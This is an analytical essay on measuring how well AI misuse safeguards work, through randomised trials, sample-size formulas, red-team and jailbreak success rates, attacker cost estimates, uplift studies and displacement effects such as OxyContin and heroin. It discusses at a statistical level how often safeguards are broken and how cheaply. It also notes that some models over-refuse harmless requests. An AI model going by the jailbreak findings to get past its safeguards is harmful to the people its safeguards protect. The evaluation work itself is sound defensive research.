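From January to April, fraud falls from 40 to 39 in every region, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the check hardly works. Comparing regions within February or March correctly shows a 25% reduction. The regions have to get the check in random order. When Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders, it chose people who were unlikely to misuse the model, so a low rate of misuse among them would be little evidence of how well its safeguards work. The comparison also ends when the last region gets the check, which is too soon to measure harms that take months to discover.

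A company can also compare two safeguards. Los Angeles County requires its medical examiner to write to clinicians after a patient's fatal overdose, so researchers could not withhold the letter. *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) instead randomised 541 clinicians to receive either the standard letter or one that added a plan for what to do when the next patient in pain arrived. The opioid doses they prescribed fell by 12.9% more with the new letter than with the standard one. The researchers could not examine overdoses or other effects on patients.

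Comparing two safeguards shows which works better, but not whether either is better than no safeguard. An earlier trial can sometimes supply that comparison. In San Diego, the standard letter reduced doses by 9.7% over the first three months. If it worked equally well in Los Angeles, the new letter would reduce doses there by about 21% compared with no letter (1 − 0.903 × 0.871). That is a big assumption, since the trials took place in different counties and years.

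The company can test an automatic filter by varying its threshold slightly. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks everything above 70. The company could lower the threshold to 65 for a random tenth of accounts, then check whether those accounts have a lower rate of fraud than the others and whether their honest users are more likely to leave. No account would have less protection than before. But the trial would measure only the effect of blocking requests that score between 65 and 70, not how much harm the filter prevents by blocking requests that score 95.

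The company could also keep its normal checks for everyone and add another, such as a video call to confirm identity, for a random sample of applicants. It should compare everyone it selected with everyone it didn't, as in Walker's design. If it looked only at people who completed the call, it would leave out the fraudsters who gave up when invited, and deterring them may be most of the benefit.

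### How many users a trial needs

A trial has to be large enough for the expected effect to stand out from chance. Evaluators usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For rare harms, the number of people needed in each arm (each group in the trial) is roughly:

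users per arm = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of users who come to harm, or cause it, without the safeguard, and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 comes from using 80% power and 5% significance. To detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 harms per 100,000 users, a company needs about 4.7 million users in each arm, or 9.4 million in total. It would expect about 47 harms in the arm without the safeguard and 24 in the arm with it, so the result would depend on about 70 events.

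| Harm without the safeguard | Reduction to detect | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Half | 2,350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Half | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | A tenth | 149 million |
| 1 in a million | Half | 47 million |

The largest AI services can run trials of this size. Figures from OpenAI and Gizmodo on suicidal conversations suggest that ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025. A drug for a rare disease might have only 5,000 patients. With 2,500 in each arm, researchers could reliably detect a halving of injuries only if at least 1.9% of patients would otherwise be injured.

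A company also has to find out about the harms. If it learns of only one in ten, a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is recorded as 1 in 1,000,000, and the trial needs ten times as many users.

When a trial records no harm, the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate of harm. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n users comes to harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with no events among n users, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. The upper limit for the British clozapine patients comes from this rule.

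If a company tested a safeguard on 300,000 users and none came to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 1 in 100,000. That is as high as the rate without a safeguard in the earlier example, so the result would show very little about whether the safeguard works. For the most serious misuse, even a million users without an incident would leave an upper limit of three in a million, or 300 incidents among 100 million users.

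### Testing warnings in chatbots

Trials are much easier when the outcome is common. Briefly's *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* describes a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 of them had at least a mild potential to "disempower" the user, for instance by reinforcing a mistaken belief. The researchers acknowledged that they had measured the potential for harm, not confirmed harm, and suggested randomised trials as a more direct measure.

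If 1 in 50 users had such a conversation, a company would need about 2,350 users per arm to test whether a warning halved that share, and the trial could finish within days. But the share of users who have such conversations is a surrogate outcome. The company would need many more users, and a way to follow them up, to test whether fewer people made a damaging decision afterwards.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study of a tool that shows people warnings about AI risks while they use a chatbot. The researchers examined whether the warnings changed users' awareness and behaviour, and whether users found them relevant or disruptive. The study had 45 participants, which is enough to learn which warnings annoy people. But even a randomised trial of that size, with participants split evenly, could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in awareness from 50% to 86%,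 and would have no realistic chance of detecting a change in rare harms.

A large company could easily get better evidence from features it already has. If OpenAI had withheld its break reminder for teenagers from a random tenth of qualifying conversations, it could estimate how many teenagers would have stopped chatting without a reminder.

### When one arm affects the other

The calculations so far assume that the safeguard in one arm doesn't affect people in the other. This assumption is reasonable for a break reminder, but often wrong for safeguards against misuse.

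People with several accounts can be in both arms of a trial. Suppose each arm contains 100 people who would each commit one fraud, and a stricter identity check stops half of those who face it. Of the 50 it stops, 20 switch to a second account in the other arm. The company counts 50 frauds in the strict arm and 120 in the other, an apparent reduction of 58%. If everyone had faced the check and had nowhere else to go, the reduction would have been 50%. During the trial, total fraud across both arms fell by only 15%, from 200 to 170.

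Attackers who share methods can bias the result the other way. If people with a looser filter try hundreds of wordings and post the most successful ones, people with a stricter filter can copy them. The stricter filter will then perform worse than it would if nobody had a looser one to practise on. But few attackers may bother to defeat a filter that covers 5% of accounts, so a small trial may overstate how well the filter will work once everyone has it.

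When fraud harms third parties, the victims are usually outside the trial, so the company can't assign a fraud to an arm unless an investigator traces it to an account. If investigators trace the same share of frauds in each arm, the comparison is still fair, but the trial needs more users. If the stricter check also makes fraudsters easier to trace, a larger share of the frauds in its arm will be counted, and the check will look less effective than it is.

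Evaluators can reduce interference by randomising whole groups, or clusters, of people who influence one another. Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011), in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, randomised 151 Swedish primary care units, so that either all colleagues in a clinic received letters about reporting side effects or none did. In the Los Angeles trial by Doctor and colleagues, all clinicians who had treated the same deceased patient received the same version of a letter. Clinicians who had lost more than one patient belonged to several clusters, so Doctor and colleagues assigned each of them to the cluster of the first patient who died.

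An AI company could similarly treat accounts that share a payment card, a phone number or an employer as one cluster. This would miss accounts that a careful criminal had kept separate. Randomising whole countries would keep more of the sharing within clusters, but attackers can disguise their location, and there are few countries to randomise. Six countries can be split into two arms of three in only 20 ways. Even if all three countries with the safeguard did better than all three without it, a difference that extreme, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in ten.

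Clusters also make a trial larger, because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike, so each additional member adds less information. The required number of users increases by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With clusters of 100 accounts and a ρ of 0.001, the factor is about 1.1, which raises the required sample from 4.7 million users per arm to 5.2 million. With a ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 6 and the required sample is 28 million per arm. Criminal networks probably have a high ρ, since one person may control every account. The company should estimate ρ from past data before setting the trial's size.

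### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

The most serious objection to these trials is that some people in the comparison arm will suffer harm that the safeguard would have prevented. In the trial with 4.7 million users per arm, about 24 people will be harmed in this way if the safeguard works as expected. This may be acceptable when the harm is a small theft that a bank refunds, but it would not be acceptable for suicides if the company already had good reason to think the safeguard worked.

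Supporters of trials can reply that the company often doesn't know whether the safeguard works, and that not finding out also harms people. If the company serves 100 million people, a safeguard that prevents half of the harm spares 500 of them from it. Without a trial, the company might drop that safeguard as too expensive, or keep a useless one instead of looking for something better. A safeguard can also do harm, which is why Harnisch and colleagues looked for agitation and deaths among the patients whose doctors got the warnings. And where a company has too few reviewers to check everyone at once, choosing whom to check by lottery doesn't reduce the number of people it protects.

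Consent is harder to deal with. The ethics board for the San Diego trial let the researchers proceed without the clinicians' consent. According to Doctor and colleagues, it did so because local officials were doing the research to study something of public benefit, and because they could not practicably have done it with consent. An AI company could often give the second reason, since asking fraudsters to join a trial of fraud controls would warn them. The first would be harder to claim because the company has a commercial interest in the result. Fraud victims outside the trial would also be unable to consent.

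These are good reasons for an outside board to approve the trial and for the company to commit in advance to publishing the result. The board should also be able to stop the trial if one arm does much worse, but it needs a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%. If it looked at the data five times and applied the 5% threshold each time, a safeguard with no effect would appear to make a difference in about 14% of trials.

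A stopping rule protects people only if the harms that occur before the trial stops are small enough to tolerate. A company testing a filter against biological weapons should keep the existing filter for everyone and randomise only additional protection, even though such a trial can't measure how much harm the existing filter prevents.

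## Attack tests and user studies of AI safeguards

To judge their main safeguards without removing them, companies rely on tests that put nobody at risk. They pay people to attack a safeguard before release, or ask volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. These tests measure surrogate outcomes, so their value depends on how well they predict what real misusers will do.

### Refused requests and false alarms

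The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so the rate means little unless evaluators also test harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four very different models on disguised requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores were within 0.08 of one another for harmful requests but spread over two-thirds of the scale for harmless ones. Some of the models were apparently reacting to the disguise rather than to what the user wanted.

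Newer tests measure both whether models refuse dangerous requests and whether they help with innocent ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced an index that scores models on both. Four of its five tests are public. The firm designed the fifth to check whether models still refuse dangerous requests under common forms of attack.

Even with both figures, it can be hard to say which safeguard is better, because that depends on how serious the harm is. Suppose two filters each screen a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A misses 1% of the harmful requests and blocks 10% of the harmless ones. Filter B misses 5% and blocks 0.5%. Filter A stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks about 95,000 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but a terrible one if they concern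 rude jokes.

### How often attacks succeed

In an attack test, or red-team exercise, people or programs try to get past the safeguards. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that this rate is sensitive to how testers configure the attack.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a test with one attempt per request gives a success rate of 2%, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Account bans could stop the attacker long before the hundredth attempt, but a test of the model alone doesn't include bans.

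Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several automatic methods. One counts every response that lacks any of 37 standard refusal phrases, so even a useless answer can count as a success. Another grades harm from 1 to 5 and counts anything from 3 upwards. A tool that looks for toxic language can miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded. For one type of attack, it flagged 3 of 1,040 responses and missed all 48 that were actually successful, which would have put the success rate at 0.3% instead of 4.6%.

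Some successful jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of dangerous help. No agreed scale existed for rating their severity, so Anthropic has drafted one with partner organisations. Anthropic also lists which cyber harms Fable 5's filters are meant to prevent and which they are not. A tester who ignores the list could record a failure where the filter worked as designed.

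Companies often stack several safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates gives the combined rate only if the failures are unrelated. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks will get past both when the failures are unrelated, but 10% will if the same attacks defeat both filters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an attempt to measure this overlap among seven safeguards. The measurement worked for weak safeguards but failed for a strong one. That safeguard blocked 96% of the attacks in one set of tests, which left almost no failures to compare, so evaluators know least about how the strongest safeguards overlap.

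Results for individual attacks were also unstable. In tests on a second model, the researchers repeated their measurements for the six weaker safeguards and got reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.47, where 1 means the repeat matched perfectly. A single run can give a fair average over many attacks but still predict poorly which attacks will work in a later run.

### The time and money an attacker needs

Attackers can probably defeat most safeguards with enough effort, so some testers measure how much effort that takes. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost to an attacker of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

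Because the conditions were identical for all four models, the results are good evidence that some companies protect their models much better than others. A price of $300 would deter hardly anyone serious about such an attack. It is less clear whether the safeguards that held would still hold months later, since attackers keep working after a test ends.

Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of attacks. If attackers discover such jailbreaks at a steady rate, then by the rule of three, this result rules out only rates above about three per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At a rate just under that limit, 10,000 people who each spent an hour trying after release would make about 30 discoveries. A serious jailbreak technique did appear within weeks.

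The first attacker may spend six months finding a method that the next may copy in a minute. Evaluators should report the effort needed to find the method and the effort needed to use it, and should treat the first as the relevant figure only until someone shares the method.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Many published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, such as biased answers to set questions. Another 33 searched for new forms of known risks, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

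Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) scored safety only as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The review covers benchmarks for bias and toxicity as well as misuse, so these figures don't describe red-team tests of misuse safeguards in particular. Pass-or-fail scoring can also be adequate when all the test requests are about equally dangerous. But a company that combines insults and weapons instructions in one score can improve the score by fixing only the insults.

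A benchmark score also doesn't measure how often users make harmful requests. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 2% of a benchmark's harmful requests, and each receives 100 million requests a year. If one in 100,000 requests to the first chatbot is harmful, it will give about 20 harmful answers a year. If one in 5,000 requests to the second is harmful, it will give about 400. Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting for how often harmful requests occur, and show that estimated risk can differ about tenfold between systems with similar scores.

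To estimate harm from harmful answers, an evaluator must also know what the answers enabled people to do. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. For a safeguard against misuse, a better score predicts less harm only if the test requests resemble what misusers need, the testers are at least as capable and persistent as the misusers, and the blocked answers would have made a difference. The last condition fails if people can get equivalent help elsewhere, such as from a downloadable model.

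Tests must also cover the product that is actually sold. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. A score for Fable 5 would be weak evidence about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The paper also recommends that companies publish false alarm rates and report how a model performs once someone has got past its safeguards.

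Small choices in testing can change a model's safety scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports on five benchmarks and concludes that their scores depend on the testing procedure and are not fixed properties of a model. A regulator who sets a pass mark therefore has to specify the procedure too. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well, but did much worse on harms that depend on values or context.

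### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

A low rate of harmful answers can mean that the safeguards work or that the model knows too little to be dangerous. To tell which, a company has to test the model before and after adding safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies at the time reported only one of these results.

Bowen and colleagues tried to measure both how much chemistry four older models knew and how often they complied with dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

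| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The compliance rates for o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were similar, but o1's safeguards blocked access to more knowledge. Someone who defeated both sets of safeguards would probably have found o1 more useful. The exam scores are only a rough guide to how useful a model would be, because answering chemistry questions is much easier than helping someone carry out an attack.

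### From an attacker's time to expected harm

None of these results shows whether a safeguard is good enough. For example, a company may not know whether the 40 hours testers need to get past a safeguard is a lot. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn the hours into an estimate of expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that the purpose is to let companies set thresholds for test results and base release decisions on them.

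The example concerns an imaginary company and a single route to large-scale harm. It covers only novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Only a project that lasts more than two weeks counts as an attempt.

The company first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A paid red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

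The company tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the main test. Testers keep their accounts, but the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes two days and a tester would have been banned five times, the company adds ten days. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team couldn't try.

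Next, experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work, once for a world without the model and once for a world with the unprotected model. The company then stretches the second curve by the evasion time:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. If a novice would need an extra 60 days to evade the safeguards for the requests made in 30 days of work with the unprotected model, then 90 days with the protected model give the same chance of success as 30 days without safeguards.

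The last step brings in how long attackers are willing to persist:

Expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The company calculates the expected harm from releasing the protected model and subtracts the expected harm if it had released no model. (In the published equation for harm without a model, Clymer and colleagues use the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.) The calculation has seven inputs, and only one comes directly from a test of the safeguards.

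| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, with expert adjustments |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert estimate, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert estimate, informed by the same tests |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert estimate |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert estimate |
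| Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| Damage per success | Expert estimate |

### A small version with numbers

Suppose experts expect 50 attempts a year at some cyberattack, each of which would do $10 million of damage if it succeeded. The safeguards triple the time an attacker needs. The table gives the chance of success for attackers with different amounts of patience.

| | Gives up after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | Average |
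|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Success without the model | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Success with the unprotected model | 2% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Success with the protected model | 0% | 2% | 6% | 1.8% |

Someone who works with the protected model for three months gets as far as he would in one month without safeguards, so his chance of success is 2%. In six months he gets as far as he would in two months without safeguards, and the experts estimate his chance at that point to be 6%.

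With 50 attempts, the expected damage is $5.5 million a year without the model, $40 million with the unprotected model and $9 million with the protected one. Releasing the protected model adds $3.5 million a year, so the company can release it if its limit is $5 million. The safeguards prevent $31 million, or 78%, of the yearly damage expected with the unprotected model.

The next table changes one input at a time. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

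| Change | No model | Unprotected | Protected | Added by the release | Share prevented by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 40 | 9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 500 attempts a year | 55 | 400 | 90 | 35 | 78% |
| Half of attackers persist for six months, and only a fifth stop after one | 11.5 | 67 | 18 | 6.5 | 73% |
| Evasion takes half as long | 5.5 | 40 | 16 | 10.5 | 60% |
| Everyone can copy a working jailbreak | 5.5 | 40 | 40 | 34.5 | 0% |

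The number of attempts is probably the weakest input, because experts have few past cases to draw on and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If they underestimated it by that much, the added harm would be ten times higher, or seven times the company's limit. The 78% wouldn't change, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when one expected harm is divided by another. A company can therefore be fairly confident about the percentage of harm its safeguards prevent without knowing whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

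The percentage is instead sensitive to the evasion time. Halving the evasion time triples the harm the release adds. Evasion time is the input the red team measures and the one most likely to change suddenly after release.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions in their model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a company can make all six conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. This is easy for a number such as attempts per year, but harder for assumptions about how attackers behave.

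The model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Real attackers would adapt. They might ask the protected AI only for the parts it will answer and do the rest with other tools, in which case the test would overstate the protection. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, although attackers who share methods make one another's attempts more likely to succeed. Finally, it treats time as the only way a safeguard matters, so it leaves out any people who give up as soon as they learn that the company checks identities and reports users to the police.

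To deal with new jailbreaks, the company would keep testing after release and fix a dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to finish their projects, so a fix within a month would be fast enough. It would be far too slow for harms that take a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

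The published outline of the argument depends heavily on judgement. It offers only "expert assessment" as evidence that the test requests are realistic, the six assumptions are conservative and the experts' own estimates are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right, mainly because a company using the model has to write down its guesses where outsiders can dispute them. A single figure for expected harm, without the range, would be worse than the test results alone.

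### Uplift studies

Some of these guesses could be replaced with measurements. An uplift study asks people to attempt a task with and without an AI model and compares how well they do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. The comparison group should have search engines and other tools that people normally use, since taking these away would exaggerate the model's contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model on its own. If it can nearly complete the task unaided, a person in the study may only be passing on its answers.

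Attack tests usually stop when the model produces something harmful, so they don't show whether anyone could use it. Expert ratings don't show this either. For example, Google asked specialists to judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The ratings measured the quality of the answers, but a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or fail to notice a wrong one.

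The ratio doesn't show how common success is. It is 5 whether the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, it could also be luck. If one person in 50 succeeds without the model and five in 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 5, but it would have been infinite if that one person had been ill on the day. Researchers should always report the underlying success rates.

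Companies have run uplift studies for several years, and Anthropic has reported its results as ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found samples that were too small, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. The companies used different tasks and scoring rules, so nobody could compare the results or combine them to make up for the small samples.

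### A study that isolates the safeguard

An uplift study cannot measure the effect of safeguards if it only compares people using a protected model with people using the internet alone. If the first group does no better, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been useless for the task even without them. To tell which, researchers also need a group using the unprotected model.

| Group | Share who complete the task | Uplift ratio |
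|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 1 |
| Internet and protected model | 16% | 1.6 |
| Internet and unprotected model | 40% | 4 |

The unprotected model adds 30 percentage points and the protected one adds six, so the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues want these studies to have 95% power instead of the usual 80%, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. By the standard formula, detecting the difference between 16% and 40% would take about 85 people per group, while detecting the difference between 10% and 16% would take about 810. Showing that a safeguard does something therefore takes far fewer people than showing that little danger remains. A study with 85 people per group would usually find "no significant difference" between the protected model and the internet, and a company could mistake this for proof of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues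 recommend an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the data rule out any uplift above a limit set in advance.

The paper gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. By that standard, the unprotected model in the table, which quadruples the success rate, would not be a concern. The limit should surely be lower for a task that could kill thousands of people.

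Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills. But a filter designed to catch weapons requests may not block a harmless task. Volunteers with and without the filter would then do equally well, and the safeguard would seem ineffective. Researchers could adjust the filter to block the proxy task, but then they would be testing a slightly different filter.

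Proxy tasks may also predict performance on the real task poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy only if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy could pass while leaving almost three-quarters unexplained. Researchers would have to check the proxy against other safe tasks and assume that the relationship holds for the dangerous one.

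A volunteer who spends an afternoon in a study may also give up after the third refusal, whereas a determined attacker has months and can look for a jailbreak that somebody else has found. The 80% reduction would then be an overestimate. Researchers could measure how much protection remains against a skilled attack by adding a fourth group that gets the protected model and help from experienced red-teamers. They would need to strictly control who took part and what participants could take away.

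These studies can take months, by which time a company may have replaced the model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how scores and uplift were related in earlier models, and running a full study only when the predicted uplift is worrying. This could save a lot of time on small updates. The prediction would be least reliable for a model with a new kind of ability, because there would be no comparable data from earlier models. A change to the safeguards could also change the uplift without changing the benchmark scores.

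### How much weight the tests deserve

The best argument for attack tests is that they provide the only evidence about a safeguard against a rare catastrophe before the catastrophe happens. A company can't wait for deaths before deciding whether its filter against biological weapons is strong enough. Attack tests are also quick enough to keep up with new models, and engineers can use the results to see what to repair.

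Successful attacks on safeguards deserve more weight than failed ones. When FAR.AI breaks a model's safeguards for under $300, we can conclude that they are weak without knowing how many attackers exist, though the weakness might be harmless if the model offered no uplift. When testers fail, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have lacked time, skill or imagination.

The argument against relying on these tests is that hardly anyone has checked their scores against actual harm. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that systematic data on AI misuse are very limited, so researchers have little to compare the scores with. In medicine, surveys of doctors' knowledge looked like a sensible substitute for data on patients until prescription records contradicted them. Test scores could mislead in the same way, especially if companies compete on them and train their models to pass.

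Companies could learn more by recording a prediction before each release, such as how many hours of attack the safeguard will withstand, and then publishing how long it lasted. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a similar exercise on a small scale, in which predictions written down before testing a second model were half right. Such predictions across many releases would show whether attack tests can forecast how long a safeguard lasts, even if its effect on harm remained unknown.

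## Displacement to other products and harm caused by the safeguards

The harm a safeguard prevents overall is the harm it blocks minus the harm that moves to other products and the harm the safeguard itself causes.

### The net-effect formula

Net harm prevented = B × (1 − d × r) − A

B is the harm the safeguard blocks on its own product, d is the share of that harm diverted to a substitute, and r is how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. A is the harm the safeguard adds.

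Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 harms a year. Of the people it stops, 60% move to another tool that is 80% as harmful, so 48 of those harms happen anyway. The safeguard also causes 10 harms by obstructing legitimate users. The net reduction is 42 harms a year (100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) − 10), but a company that looked only at its own product would count 100.

| Change to the example | Harms that happen anyway | Harms added | Net harms prevented |
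|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 10 | 42 |
| Everyone finds the substitute | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| The substitute is 1.5 times as harmful as the original | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| The substitute is twice as harmful | 120 | 10 | −30 |
| Legitimate users suffer more | 48 | 60 | −8 |

The sign turns negative when d × r exceeds 1 − A/B, which equals 0.9 in the original example. A safeguard that causes no harm itself can increase total harm only if the substitute is more dangerous than the original product. If the safeguard also harms legitimate users, total harm can rise even when every substitute is safer.

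The formula works only if A and B are in the same units. That is hard to achieve when B is measured in overdoses and A in weeks that patients spend in pain.

### OxyContin and heroin

Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin slowly releases a 12-hour dose of the opioid oxycodone. People who crushed the original pills could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced them with a version that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the new pills whole got the same pain relief as before.

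Surveys suggest that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether the new pill caused that rise, because the pill reached the whole country at once and states were also tightening their opioid laws during those years.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) got round this by comparing states. The new pill should have mattered most where misuse of the old one was most common, and misuse before 2010 ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The design is a form of difference-in-differences in which every state gets the measure but some are more exposed to it.

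Before 2010, states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than other states, and the trends were nearly identical. From 2011, heroin deaths rose fastest where misuse had been most common. Each additional percentage point in a state's earlier misuse rate was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths. General painkiller misuse did not predict the rise once they accounted for OxyContin misuse, so broader opioid policies are an unlikely cause. The result also held when they left out Florida, which was closing its "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with few checks. Heroin prices had not fallen more in the states with the most OxyContin misuse.

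They estimated that the new pill could explain as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate doubled in those years, and they calculated that it would otherwise have risen by only 21%. The 80% estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it relies on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test on monthly data to estimate when the trend changed. For heroin deaths, the estimate was September 2010, the month after OxyContin was reformulated. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar downturn in supply that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids doesn't explain the change well.

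They then sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the switch. Heroin deaths rose most steeply in the states where both had been above the median. Those states had many people looking for a replacement and an existing heroin market that could supply them.

### Whether the new pill saved lives overall

The evidence that people moved to heroin is stronger than the evidence on total overdose deaths. Alpert and colleagues found no significant change in total deaths and concluded that the new pill had only shifted deaths from one drug to another. But their estimates were imprecise, so the pill could also have modestly reduced or increased the total.

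Evans and colleagues likewise wrote that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their national test only failed to rule this out. In three of their four groups of states, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly after the switch than before it. In the fourth, where both oxycodone and heroin had been common, these deaths grew slightly faster. The safeguard may therefore have helped in some places and not in others, depending on how easily people could find a substitute.

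In the same paper, Evans and colleagues estimated that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. By these estimates, heroin is about 3.3 times as deadly (r = 3.3), so the benefit disappears if 30% of the people who give up the pills switch to heroin. The true threshold is probably higher, because people who crushed OxyContin were already in more danger than the average recreational user.

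A survey that Alpert and colleagues cite suggests that diversion among heavy users was well above 30%. Of 153 OxyContin users, 33% had replaced it with other drugs and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Of those who had replaced it, 70% had switched to heroin. But the sample was small, and casual users were probably less likely to take up heroin.

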